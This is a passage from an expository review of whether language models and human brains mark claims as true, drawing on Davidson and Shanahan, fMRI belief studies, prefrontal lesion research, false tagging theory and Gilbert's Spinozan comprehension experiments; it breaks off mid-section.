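Friedman and Duede's argument applies to how researchers have used probes so far. It does not show that activations lack the relevant information. A researcher could present the same claim and evidence under different stakes, then change only the evidence, and compare the activations. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset is a research task in itself, and they want researchers to combine probing with observation of behaviour in many settings.

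Smolin and Wilder's experiment gives some behavioural evidence, although they did not design it to separate belief from acceptance. They set the stakes in three ways: by giving the model a probability above which it should act, by stating the relative costs of the two possible errors, or by offering a bet. For the most capable models, a method fitted on two of these framings predicted choices in the third, using one number per case. If the models had only been accepting claims for the purpose at hand, the estimates behind their choices should have shifted with the stakes, and a single number would have predicted the choices poorly. However, nothing real depended on the answers, and the result does not show whether the estimates respond to evidence.

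### Davidson's argument that belief needs a concept of truth

Davidson required more of believers than general accuracy. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs. The argument has three premises:

1. A creature can have propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has language.

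Davidson concluded that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes at all. Truth matters to his argument because a creature can understand what a belief is only if it understands that beliefs can be true or false. That requires what he called the concept of objective truth.

The first premise is the least disputed. A man who fears that his neighbour's dog will bite him must have some beliefs about dogs and biting. Davidson supported the second premise with an argument from surprise, which the personal website Notes from the Wired summarises. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised, as you would not have been without the belief. Davidson held that surprise involves awareness of a contrast between what you believed and what you found, and so requires a thought about your own belief.

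That last step is open to doubt. Someone who expects a coin in their pocket and finds none may notice only that the coin is missing. A mind can compare its expectation with what it finds, and react when the two differ, without representing the expectation as an expectation. Even if full-blown surprise did require the concept of belief, a creature might have beliefs without being capable of that kind of surprise.

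Davidson supported the third premise by arguing that people acquire the idea of an objective world by communicating. Two speakers respond to the same object and to each other, and when their responses differ, each can see that one of them might be wrong. He admitted that this shows only how language could supply the idea of objective truth, and that he did not know how to show that nothing else could.

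Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects first that the conclusion fits badly with Davidson's interpretationism. If a creature has beliefs because an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by attributing them, animals seem to have them too. Biologists who apply decision theory to foraging often find that animals choose food nearly optimally. Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who kept silent, so he needs a further reason to disregard animals' behaviour. Roskies allows that language may be the best evidence of belief, but it need not be the only evidence, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although some patients never develop one.

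Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean three things, and at least one premise is false on each meaning. It might mean what psychologists measure with the false-belief task. A child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, then sees another doll move the marble to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for the marble, most children under about four point to the box, where it really is. Yet three-year-olds talk, argue and look for their toys in sensible places. If they have beliefs, the second premise is false on this meaning.

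The concept might instead require only some grasp of a world that exists independently of oneself. Infants a few months old look longer when a solid object appears to pass through another, which suggests that they expect hidden objects to keep existing and stay solid. They have no language, so on this reading the third premise looks false. But long looking shows only that an event violated an expectation, not that the infant understood that it had been wrong, and Davidson could insist on that difference.

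On the remaining meaning, a creature has the concept if it can attribute some mental states to others. Chimpanzees competing for food tend to go for pieces that a dominant rival cannot see, as if they considered what the rival knows. Researchers still disagree about whether the chimpanzees represent the rival's mind or have only learned how rivals behave. Roskies mentions unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey that casts doubt on some of the evidence that animals attribute mental states. According to Roskies, all three premises are true only if the meaning of "has the concept" changes between them, and then the conclusion does not follow.

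Her case is strongest against the demanding meaning, because few people would deny that a talkative three-year-old has beliefs. Davidson's view is easier to defend for animals. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves unseen into a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat is in an oak, or in the oldest tree in sight, and doubted that the question has an answer. This is a doubt about exactly what the dog believes, so one can share it and still hold that the dog has a false belief about that tree.

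### Shanahan's requirement

Shanahan made a similar-sounding claim about language models in 2022, without adopting any particular theory of belief. He wrote that one can speak of belief "in its fullest sense" only where there is a capacity to distinguish truth from falsehood. In his view, a bare model lacks this capacity. It completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" by the same operation that completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". Knowing that "little" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing a fact about stars, and he considered it a serious mistake to equate knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next with knowing where Burundi is.

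Shanahan allowed that a model stores knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. If someone said that Wikipedia knew Burundi was south of Rwanda, everyone would take it as a figure of speech. The comparison is most convincing when applied to checking. If two articles in a printed encyclopedia disagree, nothing in the book detects the conflict, and the editors have to find out which is right. According to Shanahan, a bare model likewise has no access to anything outside itself to check its words against.

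An encyclopedia does nothing with its sentences, so a representationalist or a dispositionalist would deny that it has beliefs, whether or not it could check whether they were true. A language model, by contrast, combines what it has stored to answer questions that no single passage in its training text answers. It may still lack beliefs, but for a different reason.

Shanahan described the missing capacity in more than one way. In one passage, he held that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless the system can update its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world, which is regulation for truth. Elsewhere he objected that a simple question-answering system cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, which is closer to requiring the concept of truth. The choice between these requirements matters for infants and dogs, because they can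 adjust to evidence from the world but cannot use the word "true". A dog adjusts when it stops waiting at the door after a neighbour walks in, and an infant does when she reaches for a toy where she last saw it and then looks somewhere else.

Shanahan's later writing favours regulation. In his 2024 clarifications, he wrote that the word "belief" was originally used of "living, behaving, active human beings (and other animals)". His central example is a person who wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks inside and reports back. He also explained that when he wrote that language models do not literally have beliefs, he meant that the word is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He rejected the reading that a system that predicts tokens cannot have beliefs.

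This claim is weaker than one in the 2022 paper, that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot themselves be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts. The stronger claim is about what researchers would find inside a model. It does not follow from the prediction task alone, because a mechanism that tracks the facts might help the model predict text about them.

Shanahan writes in *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, that language models' inability to find things out by interacting with the world is not an inherent limitation and that developers could overcome it in various ways. In a London lecture in May 2026, he connected his earlier paper with Davidson's argument and again held that added senses and tools bring models closer to having beliefs, according to a rough machine translation in ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026). An assistant that searches for a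 shop's opening hours, finds that its first answer was out of date and corrects it is already doing something like looking into the pot, although it has checked a web page and not the shop.

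## The search for a brain signal of belief

If the brain marks claims as true or false, a brain scan might detect the mark while someone judges a sentence. In the usual experiment, a volunteer lies in a scanner, reads short statements and presses a button to accept or reject each one. Researchers then subtract the average signal for the rejected statements from the average for the accepted ones.

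### Judging sentences in a scanner

*Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (Harris, Sheth and Cohen, 2007) was the first study of this kind on belief in general. Fourteen adults judged statements "true", "false" or "undecidable". The statements covered seven areas, including mathematics, geography, ethics and the volunteers' own lives, so a difference found in all seven could not be due to a single topic. According to UCLA Health's *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, belief and disbelief differed mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that other research links to value, emotion and thoughts about oneself. Disbelief came with more activity in the anterior insula, which responds to pain and disgust, and the researchers suggested that false statements might literally disgust people.

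Two years later, in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) at the same laboratory scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers as they judged religious and nonreligious statements. The statements came in sets of four, such as "The Biblical God really exists," "The Biblical God is a myth," and the same two claims about Santa Claus. The groups agreed about Santa Claus and gave opposite answers about God, but in both groups the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active for the statements people accepted, religious or not. Since one group accepted the religious statements that the other rejected, the difference in activity must depend on what the reader takes to be true, not on the statements' wording or whether they are in fact true.

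Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, found no region that was more active for acceptance. Their 14 adults read 56 statements. Half could in principle be checked, such as the claim that hamsters are more common as pets than turtles, and half could not, such as "Life has no meaning". Participants answered "Definitely", "Possibly", "Possibly not" or "Not at all", so the researchers could analyse acceptance separately from certainty. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, were more active when participants were certain, whether they accepted or rejected the statement. The study is only weak evidence against the earlier results, because "Possibly" made up 44 percent of the answers, and many "accepted" statements were therefore little more than guesses, such as those about the temperature in El Paso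 on a particular day. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only 14 participants and relatively few rejections.

In 2024 Martin Gerchen and colleagues separated reading from answering. Their 30 participants read statements about facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition, chose "true" or "false", then rated their certainty. The ventromedial difference reappeared, and was larger while people chose than while they read. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (2025), Bruns, Scholz and others from the same group analysed data from 27 participants who judged three-word statements, such as "I am lazy", about themselves, a friend or relative, and the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. The researchers swapped the "yes" and "no" buttons at random so that preparing to move a finger could not produce the difference.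 The ventromedial effect overlapped with the one from 2024, but it appeared only while people read, not while they chose.

| Study | Participants | More active for belief | More active for disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, 2007 | 14 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Anterior insula, cingulate areas |
| Harris and colleagues, 2009 | 30 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, left superior frontal gyrus, lateral occipital cortex | Superior frontal sulcus, an area near the central sulcus |
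| Howlett and Paulus, 2015 | 14 | None | Dorsal anterior cingulate, precuneus, some visual areas |
| Gerchen and colleagues, 2024 | 30 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex; also lateral prefrontal and parietal areas during reading | Temporal pole |
| Bruns and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex and neighbouring areas | None during reading; dorsomedial prefrontal cortex during the choice |

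Four of the five studies found the ventromedial effect, but they came from only two research groups. The regions for disbelief changed from study to study. The insula, which was the basis for linking disbelief to disgust, appeared in 2009 only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold, and was absent from the later results. The lateral prefrontal and parietal areas found in 2024 did not reappear in 2025. Bruns and colleagues thought their shorter statements might have put less load on working memory, and acknowledged that their sample was probably too small to detect weaker effects.

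### What the signal might be

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is active when people rest and becomes less active when they start many kinds of task. In the 2009, 2024 and 2025 studies, its activity fell further for statements people rejected than for statements they accepted, so calling it "more active" for belief is slightly misleading. Perhaps believing a statement triggers no increase in activity, and rejecting one just disturbs the resting state more.

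Rejection may disturb it more because rejecting a statement takes more work. In the 2009 study, people took an average of 3.95 seconds to answer "false" and 3.70 seconds to answer "true". Harris and colleagues included response time in their analysis, but only to explain variation left after they had fitted the difference between "true" and "false" answers, so their correction could not remove an effect that arises because "false" answers are slower on average.

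Confidence could also explain the ventromedial effect. The 2007 study did not measure how sure people were of their "true" and "false" answers, but the two German studies did. In the 2025 study, participants were surer of the statements they accepted (75 percent certain on average) than of those they rejected (70 percent), whereas in the 2024 study they were surer of their rejections. The ventromedial signal was higher for belief than for disbelief in both studies, so a difference in certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Uncertainty was instead associated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in both studies.

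The ventromedial prefrontal cortex does respond to uncertainty. Trudel, Wittmann and Rushworth (2020) studied people who were learning which of several sources made accurate predictions. The direction of the region's response reversed when people stopped exploring and began to rely on what they had learned. A rise in its activity could therefore indicate more uncertainty at one stage of the task and less at another.

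Thinking about oneself also involves this part of the brain. Bruns and colleagues compared statements about the participants themselves with statements about other people and found a large difference centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate. This area touched the belief area only at its edges. Gerchen's participants also showed the belief effect for statements that were not about themselves. Self-reference in the narrow sense is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, although the claims people accept may still matter more to them than the claims they reject.

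None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the signal reflects reward. The region responds to things people value, and people may find it pleasant to read something they agree with. This is especially a problem for the 2025 study, because most people like to think well of themselves and the study did not measure how flattering each adjective was. To separate belief from reward, researchers would need unwelcome statements that people believe, such as "I failed the exam", and welcome statements that they reject. If the signal followed belief, it should be higher for the unwelcome statements than for the welcome ones.

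Familiarity could matter in a similar way. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, and someone who accepts a claim has often heard it many times. Participants in the 2009 and 2025 studies were not asked how familiar the statements were.

The signal may also be a pattern across several regions that a comparison of averages would miss. In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data* (2013), Douglas, Lau and colleagues broke the scans of 14 people doing the task from 2007 into a handful of spatial patterns per person. For each person, they trained a classifier on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The classifiers distinguished "true" from "false" answers with 80 to 91 percent accuracy, depending on the type of classifier.

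These figures may be too high. The researchers kept only answers that belonged to a run of identical ones, then divided them at random between training and testing. Because blood flow responds slowly, neighbouring answers share much of their signal, and a classifier could have recognised the run instead of the belief. Even a perfect score would show only that the scans contain information about acceptance, not that anything in the brain uses it. Probes on language models have the same limitation.

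### Why the signal does not show where beliefs are stored

A participant who believes that Alexander the Great was a famous military leader held that belief before the scan and will hold it afterwards. The experiments measure her brain activity during the few seconds when she considers the sentence. That activity corresponds at best to an occurrent belief, one she is currently thinking about, and much of it may come from the act of judging.

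The subtraction makes storage even harder to detect. To accept that Alexander was a general, or to reject the claim that he was a baker, a person must recall what she knows about Alexander. If both judgements use the same memory regions equally, subtracting the activity for one from the activity for the other removes those regions from the result. In the 2009 study, Harris and colleagues detected them only when they compared ordinary factual statements with religious ones. The factual statements produced more activity in the hippocampus and other areas that support memory, whether or not people accepted the statements.

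Stored beliefs might also have no location of their own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network on statements about animals, and the same connections stored every proposition. If human memory works even partly like that, a scanner that averages over many thousands of neurons will not find one place for beliefs and another for rejected claims. Harris and colleagues saw no reason to expect any region to deal only with belief and disbelief.

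### Credulity after prefrontal damage

*A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doubt depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The study compared 18 people with damage to this region, 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 healthy people. Each participant read a booklet of advertisements. The researchers scored six of these, all based on real advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One praised the "American Quality" of luggage made in Mexico. Three of the six ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim.

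Participants then put the booklet away and marked what they believed on a seven-point scale, from 1 (the misleading claim) to 7 (its opposite). The patients with ventromedial damage averaged 3.89, compared with 5.25 for the other patients and 5.10 for the healthy group. The gaps are about 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The ventromedial patients had bigger injuries, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for injury size. The two patient groups had similar scores for intelligence, memory and reading.

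| Average belief score (lower = more credulous) | Ventromedial damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading advertisements without a disclaimer | 3.24 | 4.86 | 4.83 |
| Misleading advertisements with a disclaimer | 4.54 | 5.64 | 5.37 |

The patients were less sceptical than other people, but they hadn't lost the ability to doubt. Their overall average was close to 4, the middle of the scale, and like the other groups, they had higher scores for the advertisements with disclaimers. Asp and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much the disclaimers helped. The patients had a stronger intention to buy the products than healthy people did, but not reliably stronger than patients with other injuries.

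Because the researchers scored only misleading advertisements, they could not tell whether the patients were too ready to believe or gave less definite answers. Anyone who answered closer to the middle of the scale would have looked credulous compared with groups that averaged above 5. Including truthful advertisements would have helped, since a credulous patient should firmly accept them. The study also excluded people with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, so it cannot show that the ventromedial part matters more than the rest.

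Research on religious belief points to the same region but can be interpreted differently. Asp and colleagues cite another of their studies, in which patients with ventromedial damage scored high on religious fundamentalism and authoritarianism. *The neurobiology of openness as a personality trait* describes a similar finding by Zhong and colleagues in people with penetrating head injuries. Those with ventromedial damage scored higher on fundamentalism than those with damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex, and both groups scored above healthy people. Zhong and colleagues linked this to a loss of mental flexibility, which would suggest that the patients fail to revise old beliefs rather than accept new claims too easily.

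### False tagging theory

Asp and his colleagues explain the patients' credulity with what they call false tagging theory. Asp and Daniel Tranel set it out in a book chapter in 2012, and Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2013), in *Benefit of the doubt*, reviewed the evidence for it. Its starting point, that people believe whatever they understand until they do something to reject it, comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's experiments on comprehension. Applied to the luggage advertisement, the theory runs as follows:

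1. A reader forms the idea that the luggage is made in the United States. By understanding the idea she already believes it, in the sense that it will guide what she says and does unless something stops it.
2. The idea brings others to mind by association.
3. If none of these conflicts with the first idea, she goes on believing it. She doesn't need to mark it as true.
4. If one does conflict, for example a memory that the company's factory is in Mexico, the clash produces a negative feeling.
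5. The prefrontal cortex attaches this feeling to the losing idea as a "false tag", which weakens its influence on her behaviour. The idea itself remains where it was, mainly in the parietal and temporal lobes.
6. The search continues until she finds no further conflict.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex should therefore weaken doubt but leave knowledge intact, which fits the patients' credulity and normal memory scores. Under the theory, other prefrontal regions can supply tags when one region is injured or overloaded, which could explain why the patients still had some doubt.

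The theory has more trouble explaining why people with ventromedial damage can be gullible about a stranger's scheme but stubborn about their own opinions. Asp and colleagues answer that these patients fail to doubt whichever idea comes first. A patient who gets an idea from an advertisement doesn't use what she already knows to doubt it, and a patient who starts with her own idea doesn't doubt it when others contradict her. This answer is coherent, but it lets the theory explain both the acceptance and the rejection of new information. To test it, researchers would have to establish beforehand which idea came first.

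The imaging results do not settle whether the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tags statements as false. If it did, one might expect it to be more active when people reject a statement, but it is less active. Bruns and colleagues nevertheless consider the larger drop consistent with false tagging. Both readings are possible, because a fall in the blood-oxygen signal does not show what a region is computing. But a rise in the signal would also have fit the theory, so the fall gives it little support.

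A false tag resembles the truth tags that Herrmann and Levinstein look for in language models, and it matches Cosmides and Tooby's suggestion that minds leave true information unmarked. However, in Asp and colleagues' account, the prefrontal cortex also applies the same tag to distracting sights, irrelevant memories and unwise choices, so the tag is closer to "do not act on this" than to "this is false". For example, someone who decides against the luggage because she has just bought a suitcase has tagged the idea of buying it, although she has not discovered that any claim is false.

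### Believing as a process spread across the brain

In *Believing and Beliefs* (2022), the neurologist Rüdiger Seitz describes believing as a process in which a person perceives something, evaluates what it means to her, stores the result and uses it to predict what will happen and decide what to do. New experience keeps updating the result. Seitz does not assign belief or doubt to a single operation. A child who burns her hand on a stove can learn to expect pain from it and keep away before she has words for any of this. Later she may become aware of the belief and say, "I believe the stove is hot." Beliefs acquired from stories and doctrines, such as religious and political ones, depend on language from the start.

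Seitz argues that these steps involve parallel loops between the cortex and deeper structures. Perception, memory and reward each draw on different parts of the network. If he singles out any region, it is the pre-supplementary motor area rather than the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The pre-supplementary motor area lies higher and further back and helps to prepare actions, and he describes it as a hub that connects prefrontal and parietal areas with the thalamus. *Processes of believing* adds midbrain areas that use the chemical messenger dopamine and respond when beliefs change.

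This account fits the scattered imaging results more easily than a theory with one central mechanism. If believing includes recall, evaluation and preparation for action, experiments that use different statements or measure at different moments should find different brain regions. The account also explains how injuries in different places can disturb belief in different ways, as in some delusions. But Seitz relies largely on experiments about rewards, preferences and facial expressions, few of which tested whether participants took anything to be true. He also defines believing so broadly that it is hard to say which result would be evidence against his account.

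False tagging theory makes a riskier prediction, that one kind of brain damage should selectively weaken doubt, and the advertising study gives this prediction some support. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a process spread across the brain could rely partly on the prefrontal cortex for doubt.

### Which kinds of truth-tracking this supports

The imaging studies provide no evidence that the brain signal varies with the facts. Christians and nonbelievers who disagree about God cannot both be right, but both showed the ventromedial effect for the claims they accepted. People's judgements about ordinary matters do usually follow the facts, but we know this from their behaviour, and the scans did not test how their brains do this.

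The evidence for truth tags is suggestive at most. Brain activity differs between claims people accept and claims they reject, across a wide range of topics. A dedicated tag would produce this difference, but so would differences in effort or reward. None of these studies changed the ventromedial signal and then observed whether a person went on to reason from a claim or to reject it. The patients' injuries come closest to such a test, and they reduced doubt without eliminating it.

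Regulation for truth has the best support. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex appears to make people worse at checking a claim against what they know, even when their knowledge is intact. Studies of healthy people also link nearby areas to revising beliefs. In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025), participants made an estimate, saw another person's and could then adjust their own. They adjusted more when they were unsure and the other person was confident, which is a sensible way to correct errors. Activity in anterior and ventral parts of the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the participant's uncertainty, the other person's confidence and the size of the adjustment.

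Every participant needed the concept of truth to follow the instructions. But they used it for both kinds of answer, so comparing "true" and "false" responses could not show how the brain supports the concept.

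## Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

False tagging theory is based on the idea that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Other psychologists think that people can understand a claim and leave it open until they have checked it. The two sides therefore disagree about which claims need a truth tag.

### Two ways to tag a claim

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced the two positions to 17th-century philosophy. In the Cartesian model, named after René Descartes, a person stores a claim unmarked, then assesses it and marks it as true or false. In the Spinozan model, named after Baruch Spinoza, a person believes a claim in the act of understanding it and marks only the claims she later rejects.

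Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library that has to keep fiction apart from non-fiction. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work if most of the books are non-fiction, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone has read it.

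On the Spinozan model, a person cannot understand a claim without either believing or rejecting it. When Othello wonders whether Desdemona has been unfaithful, he would have to believe for a moment that she has. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum accepts this consequence. In *Thinking Is Believing* (2014), he defends the view that people believe whatever proposition comes to mind, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort.

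Whether such a momentary state counts as a belief depends on the theory of belief. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, a state that vanished before it could affect anything a person said or did would not count. The initial acceptance matters more if it lasts, and the Spinozan model predicts that it will last whenever something prevents a person from tagging the claim "false". The two models make the same predictions about people who finish assessing a claim, so Gilbert and colleagues tested the models by interrupting people before they finished.

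### Gilbert's experiments

In the best-known experiment, 35 students tried to learn words that they thought came from the Hopi language. The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so the students could not judge sentences containing them from what they already knew. A computer showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the label "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after this label, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they saw the sentences again as questions and answered "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

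A follow-up used videos of smiling men instead of sentences. Women learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending, and on some trials had to judge whether a tone was high or low. In both experiments, the interruption made participants worse at remembering which items were false, but not which were true.

| Correct answers | True, no interruption | True, interrupted | False, no interruption | False, interrupted |
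|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

With the faces, giving the label before the recording rather than after it made no difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people could not choose to treat a claim as false from the start, even when they knew it was false.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences. Students called these sentences true 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for uninterrupted ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Spinozan model predicts that an untagged falsehood will seem true, but more than a third of the correct answers lost to interruption were replaced by answers other than "true". The researchers did show that the students had no general habit of guessing "true". When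 students failed to recognise that a sentence was new, they called it false more often than true.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) later tested whether people act on claims they know to be false. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the study, participants played the judge and read reports of robberies that mixed true and false statements, knowing which were which. The false statements made the crime sound either worse or more excusable. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5.

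According to the website Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 6.03 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 years when they made it sound worse. Distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. This experiment comes closer to measuring belief than the vocabulary test does, because participants used the false information in a decision. But it does not show that they accepted each statement before assessing it. A distracted reader might take in a statement, miss or forget its label, and then rely on the statement because most of what she reads in crime reports is true.

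### Falsehoods that carry information

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor is almost useless, since the word could still mean anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this lack of information explained Gilbert's results. Someone who learns that "George owns a television" is false can instead store what that suggests about George, for example that he is unusual. With the twyrin, they can store only the original sentence and a note that it is false, and they may lose the note if interrupted.

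Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students photographs of people, each with a statement labelled true or false of that person. They had chosen the statements by asking other students how much each would reveal about someone. For statements that revealed little when false, such as "This person walks barefoot to work", interruption again made people misremember false statements as true. It had no such effect for statements that were informative when false.

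The researchers then tested how people process a statement before they know whether it is true. After reading a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", 16 students saw a string of letters and decided whether it was a word. If the statement had brought optimism to mind, they should have recognised "optimist" quickly. They took 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was labelled "true", 721 when it was labelled "false", and 698 when the label had not yet appeared. On the Spinozan model, an unlabelled statement should have sped up recognition as much as a true one. A defender could reply that the label "true" strengthens a belief the reader already has, but would then have to explain why the time for unlabelled statements was so much closer to the time for false ones.

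### Separating memory from guessing

People who have forgotten a label may guess, so a count of correct answers mixes guesses with memories. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, report that earlier experiments by Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder separated the two and mostly found equally good memory for truth and falsity. In one experiment, undistracted people remembered truth better than falsity. In another, distraction impaired memory for the label "true", even though on the Spinozan model a true claim needs no tag that distraction could disrupt.

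Nadarevic and Bell tested the Cartesian and Spinozan models alongside a third, the expectation-violation account, which holds that people tag claims that surprise them. On this account, people tag falsehoods when they expect the truth, but tag true claims when they are reading propaganda. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis before collecting data from 208 people.

Participants read 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam made without additives. A green badge meant a consumer institute had found the claim true, a red badge meant the institute had found it false, and no badge meant nobody had checked it. One group saw 36 claims with green badges and 12 with red, the other saw 12 with green and 36 with red, and both saw 12 with no badge. Participants then saw the claims again, mixed with 30 new ones, and said which they had seen before and with which badge.

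To separate memory from guessing, Nadarevic and Bell used a statistical model that lists every route to an answer. For a claim that had a green badge, the probability that a participant answers "true" is

P = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a·t + (1 − D)·b·g·u.

The first term covers people who recognise the claim (probability D) and remember its badge (d). The second covers those who recognise the claim but forget the badge, then guess that there was one (a) and that it was green (t). The third covers those who don't recognise the claim but guess that they have seen it (b), that it had a badge (g), and that the badge was green (u). Researchers can estimate these probabilities separately by using the answers to all the types of claim together.

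The estimates for the group that saw mostly red badges show why this is necessary. They imply that the group answered correctly for about 41 percent of the claims with a green badge and 47 percent of those with a red one. The red score was higher because members tended to guess "red", which was usually right. When they recognised a claim, they remembered a green badge at least as well as a red one, so a simple count of correct answers would wrongly suggest that they remembered falsity better.

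| Account | Memory when most claims are true | Memory when most claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Equal for "true" and "false" | Equal for "true" and "false" |
| Spinozan | Better for "false" | Better for "false" |
| Expectation-violation | Better for "false" | Better for "true" |
| Estimated probability of remembering the badge (d) | "True" 0.62, "false" 0.66 | "True" 0.61, "false" 0.57 |

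Neither group showed a significant difference, as the Cartesian model predicts. The small differences were, however, in the direction the expectation-violation account predicts. Nadarevic and Bell had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 0.15 or more, so they could have missed a weaker tendency to tag surprises.

The study counts against the idea that people record only falsity, but it is a less direct test of whether understanding involves belief. Participants were told to memorise the badges, and nothing distracted them. Someone who leaves true claims unmarked could still remember seeing a green badge, just as she could remember a meaningless blue one. Gilbert's vocabulary experiment has the same weakness, because it also measured memory for labels.

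The guesses show that people adjust their expectations to their surroundings. Participants who saw mostly green badges tended to guess "true", and those who saw mostly red ones tended to guess "false". This is compatible with the idea that people believe what they hear by default in ordinary conversation, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes in his truth-default theory. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, Levine (2019) writes that people passively believe others unless something makes them suspicious. Online, many people seem to start out suspicious. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods.

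### Checking claims while reading

Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann pointed out another disadvantage of Gilbert's invented words. People know nothing about twyrins, so they have nothing to check the claims against. Most claims people meet in daily life concern things they already know something about, and readers may notice without trying when a claim conflicts with what they know.

To test this, Richter and colleagues developed the epistemic Stroop task, named after the classic experiment in which people struggle to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. Participants read a sentence one word at a time and judge only whether a word is spelled correctly. A reader who sees "Snow is black" should answer "yes", because "black" is spelled correctly. People take longer to say "yes" after an obviously false sentence than after a true one, even though the task gives them no reason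 to consider whether the sentence is true.

Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, asked whether this automatic check responds to the facts or to what the reader believes. They used true and false claims about disputed subjects such as biofuels, and measured each participant's opinions. False claims slowed participants' answers when the claims conflicted with their views. When claims agreed with their views, answer times did not differ significantly between true and false claims. The pattern appeared among 84 participants and again among 226, even after the researchers accounted for what participants knew about each claim.

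This checking is a form of regulation for truth, but it tests a new claim only against what the reader already has in memory, so a falsehood that fits her opinions will pass. When Abendroth and Richter asked participants directly whether the claims were valid, participants also made more mistakes about false claims that fit their opinions.

The Stroop results show that rejecting a claim does not always require the slow, deliberate effort that Gilbert described. They do not rule out a brief initial belief, because the delay appears only once the reader has understood the sentence. A defender of the Spinozan model could say that the reader believed for a few hundred milliseconds that snow is black. But if knowledge normally removes such beliefs that quickly and without effort, the model matters mainly for claims that people know little about.

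### Repetition and implied claims

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even if they saw it in a quiz with as many false statements as true ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes two kinds of explanation. On Gilbert's view, people believed the statement when they first read it. The more common explanation is that a repeated statement feels familiar and is easier to process, and people take this feeling as a sign of truth. Statements in an easily readable typeface are also rated as truer, although the typeface has no bearing on whether they are true.

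If familiarity alone explains the effect, the effect is weak evidence about belief, because someone could rate a repeated statement higher without using it to draw conclusions. Mikell and Powell therefore tested whether reading a false statement changes people's judgements of other statements that follow from it or contradict it.

In one study, participants read the false statement "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" and later judged the true statement "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003". The statements share few words, and a reader has to infer that astronauts died aboard Columbia to see the conflict. If reading about Challenger had only made space disasters feel familiar, participants should have rated the Columbia statement as truer. On average, participants rated statements as less true after reading ones that contradicted them,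 and as truer after reading ones that implied them.

The three experiments differed mainly in how participants first met the false statements:

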